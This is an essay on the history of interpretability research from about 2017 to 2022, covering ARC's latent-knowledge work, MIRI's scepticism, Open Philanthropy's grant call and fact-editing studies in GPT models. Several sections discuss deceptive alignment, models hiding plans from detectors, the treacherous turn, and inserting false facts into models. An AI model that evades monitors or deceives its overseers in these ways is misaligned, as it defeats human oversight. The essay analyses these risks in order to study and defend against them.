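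The third step is true of the scores, but training may still favor one kind of network among those that score equally well. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* calls it plausible at first sight that training would find the direct translator, since the predictor already contains the knowledge. Someone willing to rely on that would not need to look inside the model. The argument makes looking inside a requirement only for people who, like Christiano, won't accept a method that might fail.

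Even then, the conclusion doesn't require anyone to understand a network. The report instead examines several automatic penalties. One penalizes complicated reporters, because the human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while the direct translator only has to locate a few concepts. This fails if the predictor is so large and strange that locating the concepts takes more work than imitating a person.

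Another proposal penalizes reporters for using results that the predictor computes late. This is meant to discourage them from relying on the predicted footage, which comes last. In the counterexample, a thief first rigs the camera and steals the diamond only if nobody will ever notice. Once the camera is rigged, a reporter can already predict that people will believe the diamond is safe, before the predictor has computed whether the thief takes it. The penalty then favours the reporter that stops early and gives the wrong answer.

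In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC offered other people $5,000 to $50,000 for a strategy that handled all the known counterexamples, even if a new one might defeat it. One idea was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, because the human simulator answers "yes" both when the diamond is safe and when it only looks safe. ARC's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample: the reporter could use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among stories that a person would find believable. Its answers would then depend heavily on the internal state but give no information about the diamond.

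### Internals nobody can read

Engineers might look inside a model and be unable to make sense of what they find. The argument from identical answers doesn't rule this out, and the worst-case standard requires them to plan for it.

An appendix to the ELK report discusses mechanistic interpretability as a possible solution. In the easiest case, one neuron represents whether the diamond is in the room, and people can look at that neuron instead of asking the reporter. They would still have to check, perhaps by studying its connections to other neurons, that it doesn't represent whether a person would think the diamond is there.

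In the hard cases, the diamond's presence is a very complicated function of the network's activations, perhaps more complicated than the predictor itself. Any method flexible enough to find such a function can also "make up" the structure that researchers hope to see. For instance, an interpretability tool could extract the predicted footage from the activations, work out what a viewer would conclude from it, and label the result as the network's knowledge of the diamond. The tool would then contain a human simulator, and its label would match the truth in every case that people could check.

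Interpretability researchers need a rule for choosing between interpretations that fit equally well. Christiano and colleagues argued that if researchers could state this rule fully, they could also use it to train an honest reporter, which would solve ELK. Without the rule, they wouldn't know whether their methods would still work on more powerful models. ARC therefore saw interpretability and training a reporter as closely related approaches to the same problem. It thought the larger difference was one of method, since interpretability researchers usually study how today's networks store knowledge and ARC wanted to recover that knowledge however a network might store it.

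*My research methodology* also warns that a bigger and messier model is more likely to have some neurons that people can easily understand, but less likely to be understandable in every part. Olah's car and curve detectors are examples of parts that people can understand. To rule out tampering or deception, researchers would also have to understand the parts where it might be hidden.

The argument therefore supports research on internals more strongly than it supports any existing tool. Later experiments on how well people can read a network were partly encouraging. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, researchers trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then fitted linear probes, which are weighted sums of a model's activations, to pick out the right answer. The probes usually recovered it even when the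 model's output was false, especially in the middle layers. But the researchers had created the errors and knew the right answers, so the experiments didn't test the case that worried ARC most, in which a model has knowledge that no human has.

### Christiano's comments on the call

Christiano publicly encouraged interpretability research about a month before the ELK report came out. Open Philanthropy had just asked for proposals in a text that Olah wrote and Bergal and Beckstead (2021) posted as *Interpretability*. In *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP* (2021), Christiano wrote that he was "significantly more interested and optimistic about mechanistic interpretability" than four years earlier. He credited Olah, who had championed it in the meantime.

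Christiano valued interpretability mainly because it could provide a warning. He thought that people with a reasonably complete account of how a network reached its outputs probably would not be surprised by deliberate, destructive behaviour, because they would see that the model behaved well only while someone was watching. Even a partial account might settle some disputes about how models would behave in new situations. He also noted that other plans for training safe AI often included interpretability. A warning has to meet a much lower standard than the one he set for his own research, since it can be useful even if it sometimes fails to come.

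Christiano thought the bottleneck in interpretability was that researchers almost never understood anything well. He wasn't worried that the work covered only tiny parts of networks, because he thought researchers could deal with scale later. If they learned to explain small pieces reliably, he thought there was a very good chance they could automate the steps efficiently enough to apply them to the largest models. He would reconsider if researchers explained many small circuits and the work got no easier.

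Christiano's favorite experiment came from the Circuits thread. Olah and his colleagues at OpenAI switched off a set of curve-detecting neurons, which reduced the network's accuracy by 3.3%. Replacing them with a version set by hand recovered about half of that loss. Christiano thought that replacing part of a network without making it worse would be stronger evidence of understanding than anything else the field had.

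He also explained that recovering half the loss wasn't enough. Switching neurons off may do unusual damage, so even a crude substitute that matched a few overall statistics might recover that much. The sample was also small, and curve detectors may be among the easiest neurons to explain. Christiano suggested "finishing the job" on them as a strong candidate for someone's first applied alignment project. He would once have worried that others wouldn't appreciate such work, but the "consensus about the centrality of interpretability" had made him less concerned. If he was right about that consensus, the shift in opinion was well under way by late 2021, before most of the training programmes existed.

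Christiano was still pessimistic about hard cases. He expected that training a model not to appear to have certain thoughts would lead it to hide them, and he didn't know whether any interpretability method would still work then. He suspected that many neurons were "complicated messes" that made sense only together with many others, like single transistors in a computer. He also feared that researchers would move to larger models too early, because the most readable parts of a network might become clearer with size while the least readable parts became harder to understand.

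Christiano's comments are good evidence that a worst-case theorist could support interpretability without believing that it met the worst-case standard, but weaker evidence that worst-case arguments caused the shift. His fear of hidden misbehaviour explains why he wanted to look inside models, but when he explained his growing optimism, he credited Olah, whose case for interpretability didn't depend on the worst-case standard.

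### Explanations that people needn't understand

Of the approaches in the ELK report, its authors were probably most excited about examining why a reporter's answers fit together, though they described this idea as "pretty vague". People expect, for example, that a diamond in the room after ten minutes will probably still be there after eleven. One reporter might meet this expectation because the predictor has a neuron for each of the two facts and a strong connection between them. Another might meet it by searching for a story that people would find consistent. If researchers could trace these reasons automatically, they might be able to tell an honest reporter from a human simulator.

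To do this they needed to define a reason. In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (November 2022), Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu studied heuristic arguments. Proving that a large network behaves well on every input is probably infeasible. A heuristic argument gives only a best estimate, which later arguments can change. One starts by assuming that two quantities are unrelated until someone points out a connection, which is written E[*XY*] = E[*X*]E[*Y*], where E stands for the average.

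Suppose two neurons are each active on 10% of inputs, and a network raises an alarm only when both are active. With no further information, the estimated alarm rate is 10% of 10%, or 1%. Someone then notices that both neurons take their input from the same earlier neuron, and works out that the second is active on half the inputs that activate the first. The estimate rises to 5%. Running the network on a thousand inputs might produce the same figure, but wouldn't explain how it arises from the network's structure.

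The paper proposed doing this systematically with a "heuristic estimator", which would take a quantity and a set of arguments and return an estimate. It listed properties a sensible estimator should have and found that no existing candidate had them all. The main open problem was whether any estimator could use the good arguments without bad ones distorting its estimate.

Later that month, in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, Christiano described how ARC hoped to use such explanations. Engineers would first collect cases in which they trusted that the diamond was safe. They would then search for an explanation of why the predictor expects to see a diamond on camera in those cases. That explanation should depend on a real diamond being in front of the lens. When the system proposed a new plan, they would check whether the same explanation still accounted for the prediction. If the diamond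 appeared on screen because of a hacked camera, the explanation would no longer account for it, and the plan would be flagged as an anomaly.

The explanation could be as long and as hard for people to understand as the network itself, provided that a computer could find and check it. The method could therefore in principle work on internals that no person can read, which might make interpretability viable in the worst case. The method might also help with deceptive alignment, because if a model behaves well only while it detects signs of training, a good explanation of its behaviour has to include those signs and would stop applying when they disappeared. Redwood Research was meanwhile developing causal scrubbing, a more practical way to test explanations that people had written.

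One difficulty with the plan is that some behaviour may have no explanation shorter than running the whole network, which the ELK report called a "just because" reason. Engineers can't use such an explanation to tell whether a new case works in the usual way. An explanation might also be so loose that it covers both the real diamond and the hacked camera, or so strict that a harmless change, such as different lighting in the vault, raises an alarm. The engineers also need to be right that nobody tampered with the cameras in the cases they started from.

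In December 2021 Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution to ELK was possible, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. By the end of 2022 ARC had no training method that passed its own worst-case test. Its research now depended on making the idea of an explanation precise, which was work for mathematicians more than for people who inspect neurons. Whether ARC's theorists count as interpretability researchers therefore depends on whether they are classified by their goals or by their daily work.

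## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's doubts about interpretability

Researchers at MIRI were more pessimistic than Christiano about almost every approach to alignment. Christiano imagined bad cases to test his methods, and thought some of those cases unlikely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its executive director, expected bad cases to happen. They doubted that interpretability would prevent a disaster, but both wanted people to do more of it.

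### The failure of MIRI's own programme

In 2017 MIRI began looking for a new basis for AI that wouldn't depend on gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights that trains neural networks. One aim was to find parts of cognition that could be "very transparent as cognition". Engineers might then have understood a system as they built it, instead of having to analyze it afterward.

In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that this project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He didn't know whether to blame their execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. Part of the problem was the pace, which they thought was too slow for the work to be ready before someone built artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with human-level ability in most fields. Some of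 the staff left, some tried to rescue the project and others moved on to new experiments. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced that the institute was looking for "new angles of attack".

This left the field with fewer theoretical alternatives to interpretability. MIRI still had money and expected to spend between $6 million and $7.5 million in 2021, about as much as before. Open Philanthropy had provided $4.38 million in 2020, more than two thirds of MIRI's support that year. But MIRI no longer had a main programme for a new theorist to join, and it had kept most of the work secret, so outsiders couldn't easily continue it.

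Some theoretical work continued in public. Scott Garrabrant was developing Cartesian frames, a way to describe an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and its environment. Vanessa Kosoy was working on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses one has considered. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (July 2022), Soares estimated that three to six people were attempting this kind of work. He expected that, at the pace of the previous decade, they would need a century to understand minds well enough to align them, and he thought fifty people might have a better chance.

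MIRI's failure may have made interpretability look better by comparison, but the 2020 update is not evidence that MIRI's theorists moved into the field. In that update, Soares warned that the institute's next directions would probably not resemble those popular elsewhere.

### Too little, too late

In early September 2021 Yudkowsky answered questions in an online chat, which MIRI released that November as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. An anonymous participant asked how he felt about the growth of the safety community. He replied that he felt "very grim" because almost everyone was avoiding the hard problems. He considered Olah exceptional for working on a path to "anything important at all", but expected him to get "far too little done far too late". He predicted that when a dangerous system arrived, researchers would be able to show an interesting pattern of attention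 in layer 47 but not say whether the system was plotting to kill them.

In June 2022 he repeated the objection in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of 43 reasons to expect disaster. He thought people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. But he expected several other groups to be able to build a world-destroying system within about two years of the first group, and he thought the first attempt to run a system at a dangerous level had to succeed, because a failure would leave nobody to try again.

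Soares argued that steady progress on existing models might not help because he expected a "sharp left turn", at which an AI system quickly becomes capable in many new fields while its good behaviour fails to carry over. As an analogy, he imagined someone scanning animal brains throughout evolution, with tools that decode the visual cortex and keep working as far as the primates. Then one species invents language and abstract mathematics, and the tools can't decode its new thoughts.

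Under Soares's post, one commenter pointed out that neuroscientists spend much of their time studying animal brains to understand human ones. Another replied that, as they read Soares, a thorough understanding of weaker models would be of some use, but nobody had achieved it, and once stronger systems existed there would be little time to solve whatever was new about them.

Eight researchers at DeepMind rated Yudkowsky's arguments in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*. Those who commented on his argument about interpretability mostly accepted his description of the present but were less sure about the future. One thought interpretability had advanced further than they had expected in 2017, though it was still far from explaining most of a network. Another thought researchers could develop a better understanding and mainly doubted whether they could do it in time.

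Yudkowsky's forecast has been fairly accurate about the original goal of understanding whole networks, which the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both since moved away from. But researchers might be able to tell whether a system is plotting even if they can't explain everything else it does. If so, slow progress toward complete understanding is weaker evidence for his pessimism than it seems.

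### From detection to a safe system

Yudkowsky also argued that detecting a system's dangerous plans wouldn't be enough. In *AGI Ruin*, he wrote that if DeepMind could read a moderately capable system and saw that it was planning to kill everyone, DeepMind still wouldn't know how to build a more capable system without such plans. If DeepMind refused to run the first system, he argued, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world two years later.

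In the September chat, a participant had suggested that people could check a powerful system's reasoning with help from other AI systems. Yudkowsky considered a system that designs microscopic machines and orders the DNA to build them. People might follow many of its thoughts and still not know what the resulting proteins would do. If they asked for an explanation, a smarter system could write a convincing false one, so they would need some reason to trust the system before they read its explanation.

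Olah's plan for a model that failed an audit was to throw it away and try again. Whether that works depends on how often training produces safe models and how often the audit misses unsafe ones. As a hypothetical example, suppose an audit passes every safe model and misses 1% of unsafe ones. If half of all models are safe, about 99% of those that pass will be safe. But if only one in a thousand is safe, the audit will pass 100 safe models and 999 unsafe ones out of every 100,000, so only about 9% of those that pass will be safe. The audit is therefore very useful if safe models are common, but nearly useless if they are extremely rare, as Yudkowsky thinks.

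The DeepMind researchers who commented on this argument mostly agreed with it as stated, but not with its implications. One hoped to use interpretability to supervise training, so that developers would never produce a system that planned to kill them. Another thought that conclusive evidence of such a plan in an existing prototype would dramatically change how laboratories and the rest of the world discussed the risk. Yudkowsky also assumes that a competitor would continue development. One of the eight researchers thought that Western laboratories could cooperate, and that this might be enough or at least give them more time.

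Participants in a 2019 forum exchange had already distinguished noticing a problem from solving it. One complained of a "wave of optimism" about interpretability among researchers who, in this critic's view, hadn't thought it through. Some of these researchers hoped to turn a network into readable code and have people give feedback on its reasoning during training, which the critic thought would be far too expensive.

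Rohin Shah granted that transparency tools were unlikely to satisfy anyone who wanted a proof that an AI system was safe, or who expected a sudden jump in ability. But Shah thought that if progress was gradual, regular engineering practices would probably work, because they usually do. Shah considered looking inside the system one of the most obvious of these practices. Since they achieve high reliability but not perfection, Shah added the condition that a single failure must not be fatal.

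The critic answered by citing social media recommendation algorithms, which companies kept using even though many people thought they were harming public debate. Shah replied that this was mostly a failure of coordination. Engineers could find a fault before it became catastrophic, but society still had to agree to act. The critic accepted that interpretability could help people notice that an AI system wasn't aligned, and objected only to the claim that it would solve alignment. The critic still supported the research as one of many long shots worth trying.

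Yudkowsky's argument depends on rejecting Shah's condition. A tool that catches most problems gives engineers time to learn how to fix them if AI systems first fail in small ways that people survive, but not if the first serious failure kills everyone. How well the tools work doesn't settle which kind of failure will come first.

### Training against the detector

A detector can also stop working when it is used in training. If engineers penalize a model whenever the detector finds a deceptive plan, the model may stop making such plans, or it may make them in a form the detector misses. Both changes remove the penalty, so the training process cannot distinguish between them. Yudkowsky wrote in *AGI Ruin* that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability". Christiano had the same worry about training a model not to appear to have certain thoughts.

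The argument shows that training can produce evasion, but not that it usually will. That depends on whether evasion is the easier change for gradient descent to find, which may differ between detectors. One of the DeepMind researchers called this an important point to be careful about. Another complained that Yudkowsky had made a deceptive model sound certain when it was unclear whether training would produce a deceptive or an aligned one. A third wasn't sure how much the problem mattered in practice. The team listed it as something to test experimentally.

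Evan Hubinger, then at MIRI, was more hopeful. In March 2021 he, Yudkowsky and others commented on a draft of Cotra's essay about aligning narrowly superhuman models. Hubinger agreed that once a model was trying to trick interpretability tools, "we've already lost". He wanted to use the tools earlier, to learn how training produces deception and design a process that avoids it. He thought gradient descent was usually too dumb to fool a careful overseer, but a deceptive model might be smart enough to. Shah similarly argued that people who can see a model's reasoning can select models that get the right answer for the right reason.

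Cotra preferred not to train models against the tools at all. If engineers use a detector only to examine finished models, training does not directly reward evading it. But if they adjust the training after every alarm and release the first model that passes, they are still selecting for models that evade the detector, only more slowly. Yudkowsky expected the warnings to stop eventually in any case, once a model was capable enough to hide both its thoughts and its intention to hide them.

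Another participant in the 2019 exchange had argued that a tool's errors needn't be dangerous. Engineers design bridges without quantum mechanics, and the bridge doesn't exploit the small inaccuracies in their calculations. The participant later accepted that some models could exploit such errors, and that simple uses of transparency tools can fail when a model is deceptive.

### Worth funding, but not enough

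Neither Yudkowsky nor Soares opposed funding interpretability research. In the draft of her essay, Cotra had written that MIRI regarded virtually all research outside MIRI as near-useless. She changed the passage after Yudkowsky objected that it was unfair. He wrote that every year or two he asked Olah whether Olah had all the resources he could use, or reminded Open Philanthropy that he wished it were possible to spend a billion dollars on that research.

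Six months later, in the September chat, Yudkowsky said that more money for alignment "just produces more low-quality work", and in *AGI Ruin* he predicted that a billion dollars would produce mostly noise. These remarks were about the whole field, and they are consistent with his support for Olah if he thought the field lacked good researchers more than money. On that reading, he would have given Olah's team whatever it could use, but doubted donors could create many more teams like it.

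Soares endorsed "humanity putting more effort into interpretability", and made it an exception to his complaint that most newcomers to alignment chose research that seemed doomed. But he thought it would solve the central problem only under three conditions. The tools would have to keep working on difficult concepts after the sharp left turn, the AI system would have to be built so that people could direct it toward a goal they chose, and the tools would have to give people a deep enough understanding to do so.

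He was sceptical about all three and thought researchers were aiming at much easier targets. He thought interpretability was more likely to strengthen some other plan, if anyone found one. He also feared that people would use it to make AI more capable long before it was good enough to make AI safe. On another occasion, Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI, quoted Soares as saying he would be impressed if researchers understood models well enough to predict the abilities and quirks of the next generation before running it.

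Others at MIRI rated interpretability even higher. In his comments on Cotra's draft, Hubinger called research on making language models transparent the most valuable direction within standard machine learning. Bensinger thought the field's big bottleneck was understanding AI systems. People who expected most alignment work to fail could easily prefer interpretability, because they expected the alternatives to fail.

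### A bounty for visible thoughts

MIRI also spent some of its own money on making models easier to interpret. On 29 November 2021, it announced the Visible Thoughts Project, which offered $1.2 million to writers who could produce a new kind of training data (MIRI, 2021). MIRI's *December 2021 Newsletter* (2021) advertised the bounty alongside Yudkowsky's chat.

The data came from a game in which a player types actions and a narrator continues the story. MIRI wanted authors to write down what they were thinking as they wrote each passage. In its sample, a student at a magical academy hears a shout. According to the author's notes, it comes from Morven, a fire mage who has seen a zombie, and the student's roommate recognises the voice but doesn't know about the zombie. In the next passage, the roommate says it sounds like Morven and hopes nobody is about to set the academy on fire.

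MIRI planned to train a language model to write such notes before each part of a story. An observer could then use the notes to predict what would happen next. People could also change a note, and if the story changed with it, that would be some evidence that the model was using its notes.

The institute called its Visible Thoughts Project less ambitious than Olah's circuits work, because it would leave the network a black box. A model might write sensible notes while other computation determined the story it wrote. Yudkowsky similarly wrote in *AGI Ruin* that words capture only the surface of human thought. MIRI wanted to try something different from circuits research, which it said "deserves all possible dollars that can be productively spent on it", and didn't claim that its own approach was better.

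MIRI offered $20,000 for each of the first ten stories, and $1 million to anyone who showed they could produce a hundred more. Each story was to have about 1,000 steps and 300,000 words, mostly notes. MIRI estimated that a skilled author would need two months to write one. The budget was about a sixth of what MIRI had spent in 2020. Soares didn't have much hope for alignment plans that relied on readable thoughts, but he and Yudkowsky wanted evidence quickly. They also hoped to find people who could manage projects, because they thought MIRI's main constraint was a shortage of such people. MIRI had tried to build the dataset privately in mid-2021 and found the work too slow.

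By January 2022 one team had submitted a partial story of 266 steps that met the standard. In March 2023 MIRI withdrew the $20,000 prizes and began paying $10 a step for new stories, half the earlier rate. It shut the project down in May 2024. Most of the money was meant for fiction writers, so even completing the dataset would have brought few people into interpretability research.

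## Open Philanthropy's 2021 call for interpretability proposals

Yudkowsky had told Open Philanthropy that he wished it were possible to spend a billion dollars on interpretability. In autumn 2021, Open Philanthropy asked researchers for interpretability proposals, offering up to $1 million per project. Asya Bergal and Nick Beckstead ran the call, which covered alignment research on deep learning systems (the many-layered neural networks behind models like GPT-3) and included interpretability as one of four topics.

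### From draft to final call

Open Philanthropy asked for comments on a draft of its call for proposals in August 2021. It told one commenter that the call was "an experiment for us" and that it didn't yet know whether it would hold more of them. By late October it had raised the maximum grant and postponed the deadline, as a comparison of the draft with the final *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* shows.

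| | August draft | Final call |
|---|---|---|
| Usual maximum | $750,000 over two years | $1 million over two years |
| Deadline | 1 December 2021 | 10 January 2022, later extended to 17 January |
| Project description | Up to 10 pages | 2 to 5 pages |
| Guidance on interpretability | One paragraph and an empty link | The same paragraph and a long text by Chris Olah |

Anyone could apply, with or without a university or company behind them. The four topics were:

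- measuring and forecasting risks, such as models that score well in ways their designers did not intend;
- better techniques for human feedback, for tasks that people find hard to judge;
- interpretability;
- truthful and honest AI, meaning models that avoid false statements and accurately report what they believe.

The organisers wrote in August that they were unlikely to add or drop a topic. They had therefore settled on interpretability before Yudkowsky's gloomy chat in September and ARC's report on eliciting latent knowledge in December. Neither can explain the choice, but older arguments about deception could. Beckstead had commented on a draft of Christiano's *My research methodology* earlier that year, and the call quotes Bostrom's description of the treacherous turn at length.

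The list of four topics suggests that Open Philanthropy preferred work on neural networks to more general theory, but it doesn't show a preference for interpretability over the other three topics. One commenter said that a lot of useful and underfunded research applied equally well to other kinds of AI. Open Philanthropy replied that it would consider such projects if they fitted one of the four topics, but would judge them by how well they dealt with the problems of deep learning.

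Rohin Shah had barely covered interpretability in a review of alignment research published in early 2020. In *Alignment Newsletter #168* (2021), which summarised the call, Shah described interpretability as one of the few areas where nearly everyone thought further progress was especially valuable. Shah reasoned that people who understood a network's algorithm would be much more likely to catch problems, particularly if the network was working against them.

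### Problems nobody thought to test for

In the text that Bergal and Beckstead posted for him, Olah divided safety problems into known and unknown ones. Developers can easily anticipate known problems or see them in a model's behaviour. They can test for these problems, and Olah thought it reasonable to hope that human feedback would then fix them. He saw no such clear path for problems that nobody had thought to test for. Even an anticipated problem might return in a situation the training didn't cover. Olah gave the treacherous turn as the extreme case.

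Software engineers also have bugs that their tests miss, and they find many of them by reading the code. Olah compared a network's weights to the low-level instructions of a compiled program, which a computer can run but people can hardly read. If researchers could translate the weights back into something like ordinary code, auditors could review it.

His evidence that this could reveal surprises came from CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with text. Researchers who examined it found neurons related to topics including religion, age, pregnancy, disability and mental health. A neuron for Asian culture made the phrase "I feel pressured" more likely, and one for LGBT themes did the same for "I feel accepted". Most research on bias in machine learning had focused on a few categories such as race and gender, so a standard test might well have missed these associations. But CLIP wasn't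 hiding anything, so the example gives little reason to think the same inspection would expose a model that was hiding something.

Olah's case for looking inside models assumed only that tests sometimes miss problems, which most engineers would agree with. That made it easier to accept than Christiano's argument that an honest and a dishonest reporter can give identical answers in training. A researcher who thought deceptive alignment was far-fetched could still apply for Open Philanthropy's funding in good conscience.

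The organisers also took deception seriously, though it was one of several motives for funding interpretability. They listed four ways training on human feedback could go wrong, two of which involved a model that deliberately misleads people. In the August draft, these two had been sub-points of the others. But the summary of the interpretability topic mentioned only unanticipated failures and "competent misgeneralization", in which a model keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues the wrong objective.

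### Six requirements

Olah set six requirements for projects:

1. They should map a network's parameters to algorithms that people can understand.
2. A rigorous understanding of a narrow part of a model is better than a looser understanding of the whole.
3. Methods should be able to discover algorithms nobody expected, without assuming in advance what a network computes.
4. Methods should work on standard, widely used networks.
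5. They should have a plausible path to a full mechanistic understanding.
6. With enough human effort, they should plausibly scale to complete understanding, so the work must not grow exponentially with the size of the model.

Much of what researchers then called interpretability did not qualify. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) covers methods that restate a network's behaviour as rules, including "local" ones that hold only near a particular input. If a bank's network turns down a loan, for example, a local rule might be that it would have approved the same applicant with an income above $40,000. This rule could be very useful to the applicant, but it doesn't explain how the weights produced the decision.

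A researcher has to choose a concept before training a probe to find it in a model's activations, so probes can't reveal concepts that nobody thought of. Another method in the survey searches for the input that activates a neuron most strongly. Olah's team relied on this method, but under his requirements it could only be a first step, because it suggests what a neuron detects without explaining how the network computes it. According to the survey, the resulting images are also often unrealistic and hard to interpret.

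The rule about standard networks seems to exclude models designed to be easy to interpret. But elsewhere in the text, Olah said such a model would be "fair game" if it performed as well as an ordinary one and was as easy to train.

Some of the requirements, such as full coverage and no prior assumptions, resemble the worst-case standard. But Olah asked only for a plausible path to success and set no limit on human effort, which is much less than Christiano demanded of his own methods.

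Open Philanthropy later dropped most of these restrictions. Its *TAIS RFP* (2025), a call for technical AI safety research in 21 areas, invited work on probes that monitor a model's activations for signs of bad behaviour. Open Philanthropy conceded that researchers were "far from rigorously understanding everything important" inside neural networks, but argued that partial understanding could still reduce risk. Applicants who wanted to use a model's internals for a practical purpose also had to compare their method with the best one that did not use those internals. Olah had not required this in 2021, when a project could qualify by explaining a circuit well even if the explanation had no practical use.

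### One network, completely

As a long-term goal, Olah proposed that someone should fully reverse engineer a single modern network. He gave three possible definitions of success.

One method works like a proof by induction. Researchers state what every neuron detects, then show layer by layer that if the neurons in one layer detect what was claimed, the weights make the neurons in the next layer do so too. In the car circuit, they would take the window and wheel detectors as given and check that the weights combine them into a car detector. Olah noted that the same procedure could verify some claims about safety.

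Alternatively, researchers could explain every parameter, for instance by explaining why the weights connecting the wheel detectors to the car detector are positive only at the bottom. The best theory of this kind would let them predict weights before looking at them. Under the last definition, researchers would write a working copy of the network by hand, using only the theory.

Olah thought his team had roughly met all three for the curve detectors. That was generous, since the handmade version had recovered only about half of the lost accuracy. For a whole network, the closest anyone had come was InceptionV1, with about 30% of its neurons (around 3,000) understood. That figure probably overstates how close the team was to finishing, because researchers tend to explain the easiest neurons first, and because knowing what a neuron detects is only half the work of explaining a circuit.

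Olah suggested three ways to make further progress. The most direct was to find more features and circuits. He recommended this to newcomers as low-risk because they could reliably find something new, study the circuit behind it and have a fairly interesting result. Few other alignment topics offered beginners such a dependable start. Each result would also help with the next, since a neuron is easier to understand once researchers understand its neighbours.

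A second direction was to scale the work up by finding structure that repeats. The curve detectors, for example, differ mainly in their angle, so someone who understands one nearly understands them all. Olah wrote that such symmetries could simplify circuits in the early layers of a vision model by as much as a factor of 50. The largest circuit anyone had reverse engineered, however, had only about 50,000 parameters. Even with a 50-fold simplification, GPT-3 would be about 70,000 times as large.

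Researchers might also need to inspect only the parts of a model that matter for safety. Olah imagined someone discovering that all of a model's social reasoning happens in 0.1% of its neurons, where any attempt to mislead people would show up. In a model the size of GPT-3, 0.1% of the parameters would be 175 million, or 3,500 times the largest circuit. A worst-case theorist would also ask how anyone could know that deception never happens in the other 99.9%.

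The remaining direction concerned polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. An auditor who finds that a "female" neuron excites a "nurse" neuron and inhibits a "doctor" neuron would probably conclude that the model is biased. But if a neuron for wheels, women and trees excites one for cars, nurses and waterfalls, the meaning of the connection is much less clear. Olah asked whether researchers could "unfold" a network into a larger one in which each neuron has a single meaning. Anthropic later attempted something close to this with sparse autoencoders.

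He also listed questions about language models that were directly relevant to safety. One was whether a model ever represents a statement as false but asserts it anyway. Another was how models store facts, since knowing this might let people access a model's knowledge without trusting what it says.

### The awards of April 2022

Open Philanthropy made the awards in April 2022, but the published total has changed twice since. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* originally listed $14,459,002, then $15,700,072 after an update in March 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, lists $16,604,737 in a version updated in May 2025.

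| Version | Total | Recipients | Recipients in interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $14,459,002 | 24 | David Bau, Eugene Belilovsky, Ruth Fong, Roger Grosse, Monte MacDiarmid, Kevin Wang |
| March 2024 | $15,700,072 | 23 | Bau, Belilovsky, Fong, Grosse, Surya Ganguli |
| May 2025 | $16,604,737 | 24 | Bau, Belilovsky, Fong, Grosse, Ganguli, Yonatan Belinkov |

The 2024 list adds three academics: Ganguli in interpretability, Daniel Kang in human feedback and David Krueger in truthful AI. It omits the four people previously listed without an institution, including MacDiarmid and Wang. Open Philanthropy gave no reason, and they may well have received their money anyway. The 2025 list adds only Belinkov, and its total is $904,665 higher. His grant may account for most of the increase, unless Open Philanthropy also revised other grants. The 2022 list is the best guide to what Open Philanthropy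 first announced, and the 2025 total is the best guide to the programme's final size.

Interpretability's share of recipients barely changes between versions of the list. It had six of 24 recipients (25%) in the 2022 version, five of 23 (22%) in 2024 and six of 24 (25%) in 2025. Counting everyone who appears in any version, it had eight of 28 (29%). In the 2022 version, human feedback and truthful AI were larger groups, with seven recipients each. Two more recipients worked on measuring risks, and two didn't fit any of the four topics.

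None of the versions divides the money by topic. If all 24 recipients in 2022 had received the same amount, interpretability would have got $3.6 million. The usual limit of $1 million a project would have held its six recipients to about $6 million in total, though the rules allowed exceptions. The number of awards also depended on who applied, so interpretability's quarter share of the recipients could mean that Open Philanthropy was only moderately keen on it, or that few people could yet write a proposal that met Olah's requirements.

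Open Philanthropy also funded interpretability outside the call, including through its grants to Redwood Research.

### Where a model keeps its facts

David Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, worked on Olah's question about how models store facts. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) studied GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that anyone could download.

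The model predicts "Seattle" after the words "The Space Needle is in downtown". The researchers recorded the model's activations during a normal run. They ran it again with random noise added to the words "Space Needle", so that it would probably get the city wrong. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored one piece of the original activations. If "Seattle" became likely again, that piece must have carried information about the city.

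The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Restoring the activations only at the last token of the subject's name in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss. Most of this effect came from the MLP layers, and little from the attention heads.

The researchers edited one of these layers to test whether they could store facts. They treated the layer's weights as a lookup table, in which a list of numbers representing the subject (the key) retrieves a list of numbers representing facts about it (the value). Suppose the Space Needle's key is (1, 0) and the Louvre's is (0, 1). Changing only the weights that multiply the first number could then make the model place the Space Needle in Paris without changing where it places the Louvre. Real keys overlap, so the method calculates the change that gives the new value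 for one key while disturbing the others as little as possible. After an edit, the model usually gave the new answer even to a reworded question.

That is a remarkable degree of control. It shows that the edited layer can store the fact, but it doesn't prove that the model originally kept the fact there. Meng, Bau and their coauthors themselves conjectured that any of the middle layers could hold any fact equally well.

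The group soon extended the method in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma et al., 2022), spreading the changes over several layers to insert 10,000 false facts into GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. The edited model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one 98.9% of the time, or 88.6% when the question was reworded. On questions about similar subjects, whose answers should have stayed the same, the model's score fell from 83.5% to 73.7%. An edit also worked in only one direction, so the researchers had to treat "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" as separate facts.

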